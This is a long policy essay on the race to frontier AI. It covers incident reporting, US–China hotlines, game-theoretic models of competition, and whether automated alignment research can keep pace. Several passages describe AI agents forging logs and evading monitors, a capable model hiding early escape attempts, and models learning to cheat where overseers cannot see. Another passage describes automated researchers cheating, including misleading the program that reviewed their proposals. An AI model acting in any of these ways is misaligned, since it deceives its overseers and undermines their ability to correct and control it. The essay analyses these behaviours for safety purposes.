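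The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to get such warnings to everyone. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send accounts of near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator, the FAA, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime. The system has collected around two million reports.

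The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% in the decade to 2008, according to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of government and industry. Nobody can say how much of that drop came from confidential reports, because engines, radar, training and warning devices improved too. But the TWA crash suggests how reports help, since another airline already had information that could have saved the passengers.

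Aviation's incident reporting is harder to copy in AI for two reasons. Removing the name from a report protects a pilot because there are so many pilots, but an anonymous report about hundreds of frontier agents could have come from only a handful of companies. Aviation also has a regulator that can order repairs. After the TWA crash, the FAA required airlines to fit large passenger planes with devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. Fewer planes would have carried these devices if the FAA could only have recommended them.

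The third difference is that AI changes faster than aircraft did. A lesson about flying a Boeing 727 stayed useful for decades, but a lesson about a frontier model may not. In the Australian case, 84 days passed between the break-in and the case reaching the government. If METR's time horizon doubles every 131 days, as METR estimated in January, it grows by about 56% in 84 days. A lesson about a badly configured gateway would probably still apply to stronger models, but one about how a particular model hides its mistakes might be out of date by the time other developers read it. Slowing the growth of frontier capabilities would keep each report useful for longer.

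### What the nuclear hotline achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, the two countries agreed to set up a direct link for written messages.

The best evidence that the hotline worked comes from the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and the United States sent aircraft from a carrier towards the scene. Soviet commanders could have mistaken this for American intervention in the war. President Johnson used the hotline to explain that the aircraft were only investigating the attack, and Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin passed the message on to Egypt. Nobody knows what would have happened without the message, but the hotline existed to prevent this kind of misunderstanding.

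A 1971 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Each also had to report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, interference with those systems, and planned missile launches beyond its own territory in the other's direction. Both countries also had to maintain and improve their own safeguards. The United States and China have published nothing nearly as specific about AI.

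The Soviet and American governments also owned the weapons, so a general who learned of an accident could tell the people who ran the hotline. Today's governments lack that advantage with AI. The hotline did not settle every scare, however. In November 1979, a training program running by mistake on American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet attack, and officers found the error within minutes by checking their satellites and radars. Resolving an AI scare would also depend on good detection.

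The number of nuclear warheads worldwide grew from roughly 40,000 when the two countries signed the 1971 agreement to about 70,000 at the peak in 1986, with most of the increase on the Soviet side. It fell only after later arms-control treaties and the end of the Cold War. The hotline and the accidents agreement made accidental war less likely, but they did nothing to reduce the damage a war would cause.

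The same limit applies to AI, perhaps more severely, because more capable models could cause more incidents as well as worse ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a channel halves the chance that a dangerous incident becomes a catrastrophe, while the number of dangerous incidents doubles every year. After a year, the monthly risk would be back to its level before the channel opened. The channel would still be worth having, because the risk would be twice as high without it, but it could not keep the risk down for long by itself.

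A hotline also helps only if governments are willing to use it. In April 1986, Soviet officials did not tell other countries about the explosion at Chernobyl, and the world learned of it two days later, after a Swedish power station detected the radiation. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. These cases don't show that a channel is useless, but governments are most tempted to stay silent when an accident is embarrassing or the other side is angry. A serious AI accident would probably create both conditions.

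### When there is no second chance

Aviation became safer because people studied crashes and near misses and then built better aircraft. But if an AI system permanently escaped human control, an incident report would come too late for people to apply its lessons, and a call on a US–China hotline would only tell the other government about something neither could stop.

Supporters of incident reporting reply that smaller failures will come first. Presumably, some agent will try to evade a company's monitors and fail before another succeeds. Developers could learn from those failures what to fix, and governments could respond with stronger measures, including limits on capability.

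Suppose, for illustration, that one in 20 serious loss-of-control incidents cannot be reversed, and that nobody learns anything from the others. People would then have a 95% chance of surviving the first incident, so a warning is very likely, but only about a 60% chance of surviving the first ten. Warnings therefore help a great deal if people act after one or two incidents, but much less if they need ten to be convinced.

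Past crises give some reason to hope that governments will act early. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline within eight months of the Cuban missile crisis. Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents. The incidents of 2026 have also had effects, including pauses at OpenAI. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies in Beijing, cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason sustained communication between the US and China has become more important.

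So far, however, governments have responded mostly with more communication. At the September meeting that produced the alert system, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. In November, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development, but the administration has shown no sign of agreeing. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited September results might already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

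The reply also depends on a technical assumption, that small failures look enough like the large one for people to recognize the danger. Agents that forge logs and still get caught fit that assumption, but a more capable model might hide its early attempts, or behave well until it had an opportunity that made hiding unnecessary. The incident record would then look better just before the worst failure. METR gave a similar warning about monitoring results.

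Governments could make better use of early failures by agreeing beforehand how to respond to each kind of incident. The 1971 agreement listed events that each side had to report to the other. A stronger AI agreement could also require specific actions, such as cutting off a model's internet access if it broke into outside computers, or suspending its training if it copied itself to them. Officials would still argue over whether an incident met the description, but they wouldn't have to devise a response while the incident was under way.

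## Do audits, tests and hotlines make rivals race less?

Tests and incident reports could also reduce risk indirectly, by making companies and governments less eager to get ahead of each other. Whether they do depends on why rivals race and what each side learns from the tests and reports.

### Why each racer goes too fast

A company that reaches powerful AI first may win most of the market. If its haste causes a catastrophe, its rivals and everyone else suffer too. The company therefore gets most of the benefit of moving fast but bears only part of the risk.

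Gan's companion paper quantifies this for three equal companies going through the takeoff period. Each divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the total hazard (the sum of the monthly dangers) before a company would accept the delay.

| Reason to refuse a month's delay | Three companies deciding together | One company racing |
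|---|---|---|
| Waiting longer for profits | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Ignoring the danger to the other two companies | 0 | 0.005 |
| Losing ground in the contest for the market | 0 | 0.075 |
| Reduction in hazard needed to accept | 0.0025 | 0.083 |

A racing company demands 33 times as much safety in return for each month of delay, mostly because of the contest. Gan inferred how badly companies want to win rather than measuring it in real companies. He assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, then calculated how much finishing early must be worth to make that choice sensible. That value implies that a company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the market, compared with one in three if all three are level.

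*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that more competitors make the problem worse. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same resources among more firms shifts the total towards speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to lose, on average, from achieving AGI. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

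### When knowing more raises the danger

Showing each side how strong its rivals really are can backfire, though it seems a sensible response to a race driven by fear of losing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), using a model simple enough to work through by hand.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, the chance of disaster is 20%. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) suggests that enmity might be low because being first may not bring a great advantage, or because a disaster may threaten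 a wider economy that the firm cares about.

In an example with two teams, enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.25, so A wins, but its safety level depends on what the teams know.

| What the teams know | A's safety level | Chance of disaster in this race | Average over all possible races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | 1 | 0% | 0% |
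| Only their own capability | 0.75 | 25% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 0.25 | 75% | 42% |

When A knows nothing, cutting corners would not improve its chance of winning enough to justify the extra danger. When A knows that B is only 0.25 behind, it cuts its safety to 0.25, because B could not then overtake it even by abandoning safety. If A knew it led by 1 or more, it could be completely safe without being overtaken. Knowledge is therefore most dangerous when the race is close, as it is among the leading AI companies. With five teams instead of two, the average risk is at least 60% whatever they know.

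Armstrong and colleagues note that sharing information can still be safer than keeping it private when enmity is low and cutting corners matters much more than skill. With enmity and maximum capability both at 0.5, their formulas give an average risk of 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if both teams know both capabilities. The risk is lowest, at 50%, when neither team knows even its own capability, but companies that test their own models already know something about theirs.

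### When secrecy raises the danger

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They study two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than a company's capabilities can grow at full speed. Whenever the most capable model is above the threshold, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits, and the further above it the model is, the greater the risk.

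The companies can either race or pace themselves by moving along the threshold together. Pacing relies on the threat that if either company speeds up, the other will start racing too. Whether the threat works depends on how dangerous racing is.

- If the danger is low, only racing can last, because each company gains by racing whatever its rival does.
- If it is intermediate, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each expects of the other.
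- If it is high, pacing can last but constant racing can't, because even a company whose rival never slows down would gain by holding back for a while.

In one intermediate example, two evenly matched companies would each earn about 16% more if both slowed down than if both raced. But a company slightly ahead that slowed down alone would earn about 1.5% less than if it raced. Both companies could therefore keep racing even though neither wants to.

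Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company sees its rival's models only at release, so a company can race in secret until then. If safety advances at half of top speed, a company that races secretly for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Its rival can start racing once it finds out, but can't catch up. So when the danger is intermediate, pacing lasts only if the delay before release is short enough. When the danger is low, pacing doesn't last even with complete openness, and when it is high enough, pacing can last however long the delay is.

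An evaluator inside the company could shorten that delay, and Fudenberg and Koh give METR as an example. The problem is real, since METR found that the recent acceleration at Anthropic came from unreleased models.

### What evaluators should share

The two models differ in what a rival can do with the information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams race once. Each learns how strong the other is and chooses its safety level, with no chance to respond to the other's choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies keep watching each other, so they can use information to tell whether a rival is holding back, which makes cheating less rewarding.

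Shared evaluations can make rivals race less or more. Without an agreement on speed, companies mainly learn from a table of test scores how close their rivals are. If they had agreed on a limit, they could use the same tests to check that everyone was keeping to it. An outside evaluator could then publish only whether each company's best internal model was below the limit, which would deter cheating while revealing little about who was ahead. However, capability-neutral measures don't include such a limit.

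A little transparency can also be worse than none. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows this with a different model, in which a company that stops cannot restart. If news of a rival's stop travels very slowly, it may be that neither company ever stops, which makes disaster certain. Faster news gives companies a reason to stop, but it also tempts each to wait for the other to go first. When each company is only moderately confident that its rival is willing to stop, somewhat faster news can eliminate an outcome in which both stop at once, while much faster news restores it.

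Companies in that model still compete even when they have perfect information. With one set of illustrative numbers, a company whose rival had made no progress would stop at a technology level of about 1.9, while two competing companies might go as far as 3.5.

### A common speed or a common safety budget

In Gan's main scenario, three companies race, takeoff lasts 18 months, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If a common rule instead makes every company devote the same share of its compute to capability research, set at the level that is best for the three as a group, takeoff lasts 69 months and the risk falls to 5.8%. The next table shows what happens if every company must also spend more on safety.

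| Compute that every company must spend on safety | Risk if each company chooses its speed | Risk under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

In Gan's model, making every company devote a quarter of its compute to safety cuts the risk by 21 percentage points. The cut would be larger if companies didn't respond by racing harder, raising capability research from 50% of their compute to 75% and leaving nothing for customers. If they had stayed at 50%, the risk would have been roughly 46%, judging from Gan's other results. Gan probably exaggerates this response by leaving out revenue from customers, which real companies need to pay for their next AI model.

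The common rule nearly halts capability research, cutting it to 0.06% of compute. A common rule that delays the end of takeoff by no more than a year leaves the risk at 47%, compared with 53.6% when companies have a large compulsory safety budget and no speed limit. Most of the difference between 53.6% and 4.1% therefore comes from slowing down for years.

Parts of Gan's illustrative model stop working if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months or carries a risk below about 11.8%, because no value for the contest then explains why companies would spend half their compute on capability research. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for takeoff range from 9 to 18 months, so some fall below the first limit. The surveys of AI researchers gave median risks of 5 to 10%, which is below the second, though not for a full-speed takeoff in particular.

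Companies might not slow down beyond those limits. If takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months and winning matters as much as in the main scenario, they spend all the compute they can on capability research. If the risk is below 11.8%, impatience for profits and the ability to ignore part of the danger are enough to push them past 50%. Within the range where the model works, the gap narrows as the danger falls. When racing carries a 25% risk, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%.

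### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is closer to the compulsory safety budget than to the common speed, but it is voluntary. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Each company promised internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team to make sure the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed.

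Gan concludes that audits will not slow the race, because each company still benefits as much as before from going faster. Audits could reduce the risk if they led companies to do more or better safety research. But when safety research becomes more productive in Gan's model, the companies speed up, which cancels 26 to 34% of the gain.

In Fudenberg and Koh's first model, better controls could lead companies that are pacing themselves to start racing. In the example above, pacing can last only if racing carries a danger of at least 0.5 per unit of time. Suppose the companies are pacing and the danger of racing is constant at 0.9. If better controls halved it to 0.45, the companies would earn about 2% more by racing than by pacing, so they would start to race, and everyone else would face a danger that pacing had avoided. Faster safety research has the opposite effect on incentives, because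 it lets companies that pace themselves advance more quickly. The frontier companies of 2026 don't seem to be pacing themselves already, so the accord probably has little restraint to undermine. Still, controls that make powerful models less dangerous could also make an agreement to slow down harder to reach.

The claim that the accord won't slow anyone down also depends on Gan's assumption that each company chooses one speed for the whole takeoff, so an audit can't reassure a rival and lead it to slow down. In reality it might, if the rival could read it, but Gan notes that the accord does not require companies to publish their audit results. The American government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models has a similar weakness, because tests do little to reassure rivals, including foreign governments, that can't see their terms. In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible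 Innovation (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework, which supports an executive order he signed in June.

The signatories have also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. Those meetings would be a natural place to discuss speed, but Gan warns that even meetings about standards may raise antitrust concerns.

### When one company holds back

Suppose only one of Gan's three companies adopts the near-halt of the common rule. The other two cut their capability research from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is a large reduction for one company to achieve, but only 27% of the reduction when the rule binds all three. By Gan's formula, the cautious company's chance of winning the market drops from one in three to about 1%.

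Anthropic invited evaluators in on its own but called for coordination on pace. This may be partly because a company that lets evaluators in gives up some privacy and staff time, whereas one that slows down alone could lose the market.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a single company's promise. If a firm commits to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. But the promise has to be convincing, and embedded evaluators could help make it so.

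Gan finds that when one company slows down slightly, its rivals' response depends on the number of companies and the size of the prize. The slowdown improves the rivals' chances of winning, so they may relax because they are already likely to win, or push harder because the prize is now within reach. With two companies, the other one always slows down too. With three, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would be worth without it, and with four, more than eight times. Otherwise, they keep the same speed or go faster.

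### Can information change what rivals want?

The best reply to Gan is that trust, common standards and evidence of shared danger could change the companies' aims, which he takes as given. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin*. If both men meant it, each company is racing partly because it can't be sure the others would stop.

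In the popular argument for racing, that fear is a reason to press on. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* summarizes the argument as "if we don't build it, then they will". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express it with invented payoffs for two countries, and only the order of the numbers matters. The right half of the table below changes their example to represent a shared danger, subtracting 1.5 from both countries' payoffs whenever either races.

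| One country's choice | Payoff if rival holds back | Payoff if rival races | With danger, if rival holds back | With danger, if rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

If racing carries no risk of catastrophe, a country always does better by racing, even when it fully trusts its rival to hold back. Once there is such a risk, the country does best by matching its rival, so its choice depends on whether it trusts the rival to hold back. Shared tests and incident reports can provide evidence of the danger, and this evidence could reduce racing without a treaty if both sides believe it and each knows that the other does.

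Lowering enmity also reduces risk. In the earlier example with two teams and full information, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 cuts the average risk of disaster from 42% to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust through joint projects, shared technology and agreed aims. They also recognize that secrecy can make trust harder to build, even though it often makes the race safer in their model. People who suspect a rival of making secret progress may race harder than they would if they knew the truth. Teams in the model can't make that mistake, because they all know the range of capabilities their rivals might have.

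Some evidence suggests that opinion inside the industry has shifted. Fudenberg and Koh cite an open letter in which more than 1,300 signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of frontier AI development. Critics reply that rules controlling that pace could protect the leading companies' profits. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that companies may support regulation because common constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. This motive is selfish, but it would still make a common rule easier to agree on. It gives little reason to expect the companies to slow down before the rule exists.

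### From companies to countries

Fudenberg and Koh think both of their models might apply to the United States and China, but they don't work out how countries would differ from companies. Some of the differences favour restraint. The companies in their models care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also counted the harm to everyone else. A government has more reason to count that harm, since its own citizens would be among the victims. Having only two racers should also help. In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe is 53% when two companies race and 75% when three do. But each country contains several companies, so two cautious governments would have to restrain all of them.

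Other differences make racing more likely. A company that comes second can still make money, while a state may fear that the winner could dominate it completely. Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could exceed 1, meaning that a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory, but they leave that case out. States, unlike companies, can also respond to a rival's progress with sabotage or preventive war.

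Chinese models also lag behind American ones. In Fudenberg and Koh's paper, when companies start unequal and end up pacing together, the leader waits while the follower keeps racing until it catches up. A leader whose model is already far above the safety threshold never waits, because it would give up too much. For the two countries to pace together in a similar way, Washington would have to let Beijing catch up, which would go against Trump's aim of preserving American leadership. An agreement that kept the American lead would presumably have to offer China something else.

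Secrecy is also a harder problem, since neither government is likely to let the other's experts work inside its companies, as METR's experts do at Anthropic. Any agreement on speed would depend heavily on how far states could check each other by other means.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country can influence whether its rival races, though they accept that racing might make sense against a rival who is certain to race. In 2025, they did not believe a race to AGI had begun. If they are right, American officials who call AI a race their country must win may help to cause the racing they fear.

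An incident channel could counter this by giving each government evidence of danger from the other's experience. But an incident report can also reveal the reporting country's strength. If Washington told Beijing about an attack like the one on Hugging Face, Chinese officials might conclude that the technology is too dangerous to rush, but they might also conclude that they are further behind than they thought.

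## Can safety research keep up with a frontier at full speed?

Even if companies and countries keep racing despite audits and hotlines, loss-of-control risk could still fall without a slowdown if safety research advances as fast as the models do. Opponents of a slowdown and advocates of pacing disagree most clearly about whether it can. Opponents think it can because better AI also helps safety researchers. Advocates of pacing think this is unlikely, or at least too uncertain to rely on.

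### Better subjects and better researchers

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe an argument against their own position. Researchers who study weak models often can't tell whether their results will hold for strong ones, so stronger models make better subjects. Strong models can also do some of the research themselves. If safety research depends on the frontier in these ways, slowing the frontier also slows safety research and gains little.

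The field's history gives this some support. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been closely tied to progress in AI as a whole. Training models on people's judgments of their answers, an alignment technique, was also key to building the first useful AI assistants. Monitoring a model's chain of thought became possible only when companies had models that reasoned in writing. Pachocki also says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol.

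But none of this shows that safety research would have suffered if the models had arrived more slowly. If OpenAI had waited another year before training Astra, its researchers would still have had Sol to study. The argument is strong against stopping before researchers have a useful model to study, but much weaker against giving them more time with a model they already have.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

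The claim that AI can do safety research itself is newer and easier to test. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* asked whether models already helping to build their successors could help alignment researchers as much. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gives the fullest answer so far.

AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known failures in small open-weight models. The failures included deception, power seeking, reward hacking, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the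 model, and the agent tried again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and another copy of Claude checked their code for forbidden shortcuts.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result it closed. Raising a model from 60% to 80% on a test would close half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and they combined the scores so that if a method made no progress on one test, its overall score was zero.

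The agents improved the models on all ten failures. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held up on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten failures. All of them had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the cost of chips for training, and the researchers earned $150 an hour.

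The people and the agents did not compete on equal terms, and Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The people submitted ideas without being able to test and revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Because the scores were noisy, picking the best of so many also overstates how good the winner is. One unexpected side effect could reduce a score to zero, which was hard on untested ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check that the model had kept its general abilities.

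That check was fairly loose and would usually miss a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The winning methods made models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Some of the improvement in safety may therefore have required a real loss of usefulness, which a company under competitive pressure might not accept.

A smaller experiment comes closer to testing whether today's models can align tomorrow's. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on aligning an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet produced a version that scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures. The version Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, scored 72%. This is an impressive result for 60 hours' work, but Sonnet had been trying to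 improve the score on that same audit. The two models were also only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the experiment provides little evidence about aligning a model that is far more capable than its supervisor.

### Failures that nobody has a test for

The automated researchers need a score to work toward, and only failures that somebody knows how to measure can be scored. Success on those failures could carry over to hidden ones if a fix for one kind of deception makes a model more honest in general, or if the automated researchers learn to find new failures themselves.

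There is some evidence that fixes can generalize to new tests of the same failure. Fixes that worked on several different tests of a failure usually worked on new ones, though fixes tuned to a single test did not. Chen and colleagues warn that fixing one failure can make another worse, which is why Sonnet had to work on all ten together. They did not ask the agents to find unknown failures, so their results don't show whether agents can fix a failure nobody has thought of. A harder experiment would plant a flaw in a model and test whether the agents could find it without being told what to look for.

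When Anthropic investigated its models' conduct in cybersecurity incidents, it acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without going beyond its permitted targets. Automated researchers could now work on the problem, but only because something had already gone wrong, and learning this way is safe only while people can recover from the failures.

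Training can also make hidden failures harder to find. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, explains how in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*. If a model cheats on 100 tasks and its overseers catch 90, training discourages the 90 but rewards the other 10. Greenblatt thinks it is unclear whether the model would learn not to cheat or learn to cheat only where people won't notice. The measured rate of cheating would fall either way, so automated researchers working to lower it would report success.

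Chen and colleagues also found cheating by the automated researchers in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, an agent retested the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the cheating produced a winning method. But the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and Chen and colleagues expect that a model more intent on high scores might tamper with the tests. Another study from Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone, which is worrying for anyone who plans to hand safety research to such teams.

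### Half as long with each model

Speed could be a problem even without hidden failures. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI development goes twice as fast, each generation of models is at the frontier for half as long. Researchers then have half as much time to learn from it before a more dangerous generation replaces it, so they know less when they reach each level of capability.

This is already happening to some extent. The version of Opus 4.8 in the August experiment scored 158 on Epoch's index, and by late October the leading models scored 169. At the recent pace of 14 to 16 points a year, that 11-point gap is eight or nine months of progress. Methods that worked on the older model may well work on the newer ones, but researchers have to test them to find out.

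Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim is conditional on everything else staying equal. That condition may not hold if automation is what speeds up the frontier, because the same automation can speed up safety research. The outcome then depends on whether capabilities or safety research speeds up more. The table assumes that capabilities advance twice as fast as before.

| Speed of safety research compared with before | Safety research done per generation of models |
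|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% |
| 1.5 times as fast | 75% |
| Twice as fast | 100% |
| Three times as fast | 150% |

Safety research may speed up less because some of it has to happen in sequence. However many agents they have, researchers can't study how a model behaves after a long training run until the run is over, and the result often determines what they should try next.

A safety project and a capability project might each take 12 months, with four months of waiting in the safety project and two in the capability project. If AI makes all the other work ten times faster, the safety project takes 4.8 months and the capability project takes three. The capability team has then sped up fourfold but the safety team only two and a half times, so the safety team does about 60% as much work per generation of models as it used to.

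Nobody knows whether safety research involves more waiting, but Chen and colleagues suspect it might. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test on one chip, whereas more serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and only in some runs. They worry that alignment will keep improving but more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Greenblatt expects AI to be excellent at research that a computer can check but weaker at subtle safety work, such as foreseeing the dangers of a new training method.

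But capability research may run short of chips before safety research does. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, and final training runs used 10%. If capability researchers need ever larger experiments while safety researchers can learn from small ones, automation might favour safety. This is most plausible for failures that small models share with large ones.

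Some of the necessary work is political and institutional rather than technical. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that passing laws, easing international tensions and adapting institutions take time, and that automation can do little to speed them up.

### How strongly AI speeds up AI research

If AI contributes only modestly to its own development, safety researchers will have time to adjust. Cunningham and colleagues model this contribution as a feedback loop. Better AI helps researchers find algorithms that get the same ability from less computing power, and those algorithms lead to better AI. The loop would be self-sustaining if it accelerated progress without any growth in the number of human researchers or the supply of chips.

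Whether AI progress can sustain itself by speeding up AI research depends on how much each gain in capability helps that research, and on how much harder new ideas become to find. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for progress to sustain itself, a one-point rise on Epoch's index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. By this estimate progress is not self-sustaining, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

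A loop below the threshold can still have a large effect. At 9%, it returns about 60% of each gain (9 divided by 15). An outside improvement worth 10% leads to a further 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, for a total of about 25%. The next table extends this arithmetic to stronger loops, assuming the rest of the model stays constant.

| Extra research productivity per index point | Share of each gain that returns | Eventual size of a 10% improvement |
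|---|---|---|
| 9% | 60% | About 25% |
| 12% | 80% | About 50% |
| 14% | 93% | About 150% |
| 15% | 100% | No limit |

Most of the change comes just before the threshold, so a policy triggered only by proof of a self-sustaining loop would take effect after a large acceleration had already happened.

The 9% figure is weak evidence, however, because it relies on engineers' widely varying reports of how much AI helps them. Technical workers in a METR survey reported working 1.4 to 2 times as productively, while Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview gave a figure of about four. Two of the economists wrote in a research note for METR (2026) that their calibration was very loose and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what share of AI companies' research budgets goes to running AI researchers. Companies could publish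 this without slowing down, and it would make the estimate much better.

METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. This is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues, since progress can speed up a lot while still depending on more chips and more people. But it means that Anthropic's safety research would have had to speed up by the same factor just to do as much work per model generation as before, and nobody has a good way to measure whether it did.

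The loop is also limited by how long each cycle takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capabilities can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training and testing a new model takes a while even when AI does the thinking, which makes the most extreme scenarios less likely but doesn't rule out faster-than-exponential growth. Greenblatt's median guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, which he expects around 2030 or 2031, four or five years of progress would happen in one year. At that pace, a model that would have stayed at the frontier for six months would stay there for about six weeks.

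In interviews cited by Lermen (2026), 20 of 25 leading AI researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei long thought that slowing down made little sense. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he says, the question was what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception, manipulation or hacking. Studying them to learn how to align dangerous AI seemed to him like trying to understand human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

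He gives two reasons for changing his mind in September 2026. He writes that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Left unchecked, this acceleration could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but Amodei thinks a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He does not treat the attack as one company's mistake, since Anthropic and others had similar though less severe incidents.

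He thinks the models that make slowing down urgent also make it useful, because they are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even one or two more years before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment. The extra time would also let outside evaluators confirm that models are safe and let the public debate how to use them. He wants companies to take long enough to align and safeguard each model, not to stop training models.

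This reverses the main argument against a slowdown. If safety researchers need powerful models to study, they now have them but lack time. It is also hard to accuse Amodei of ignoring the harm delay can cause, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

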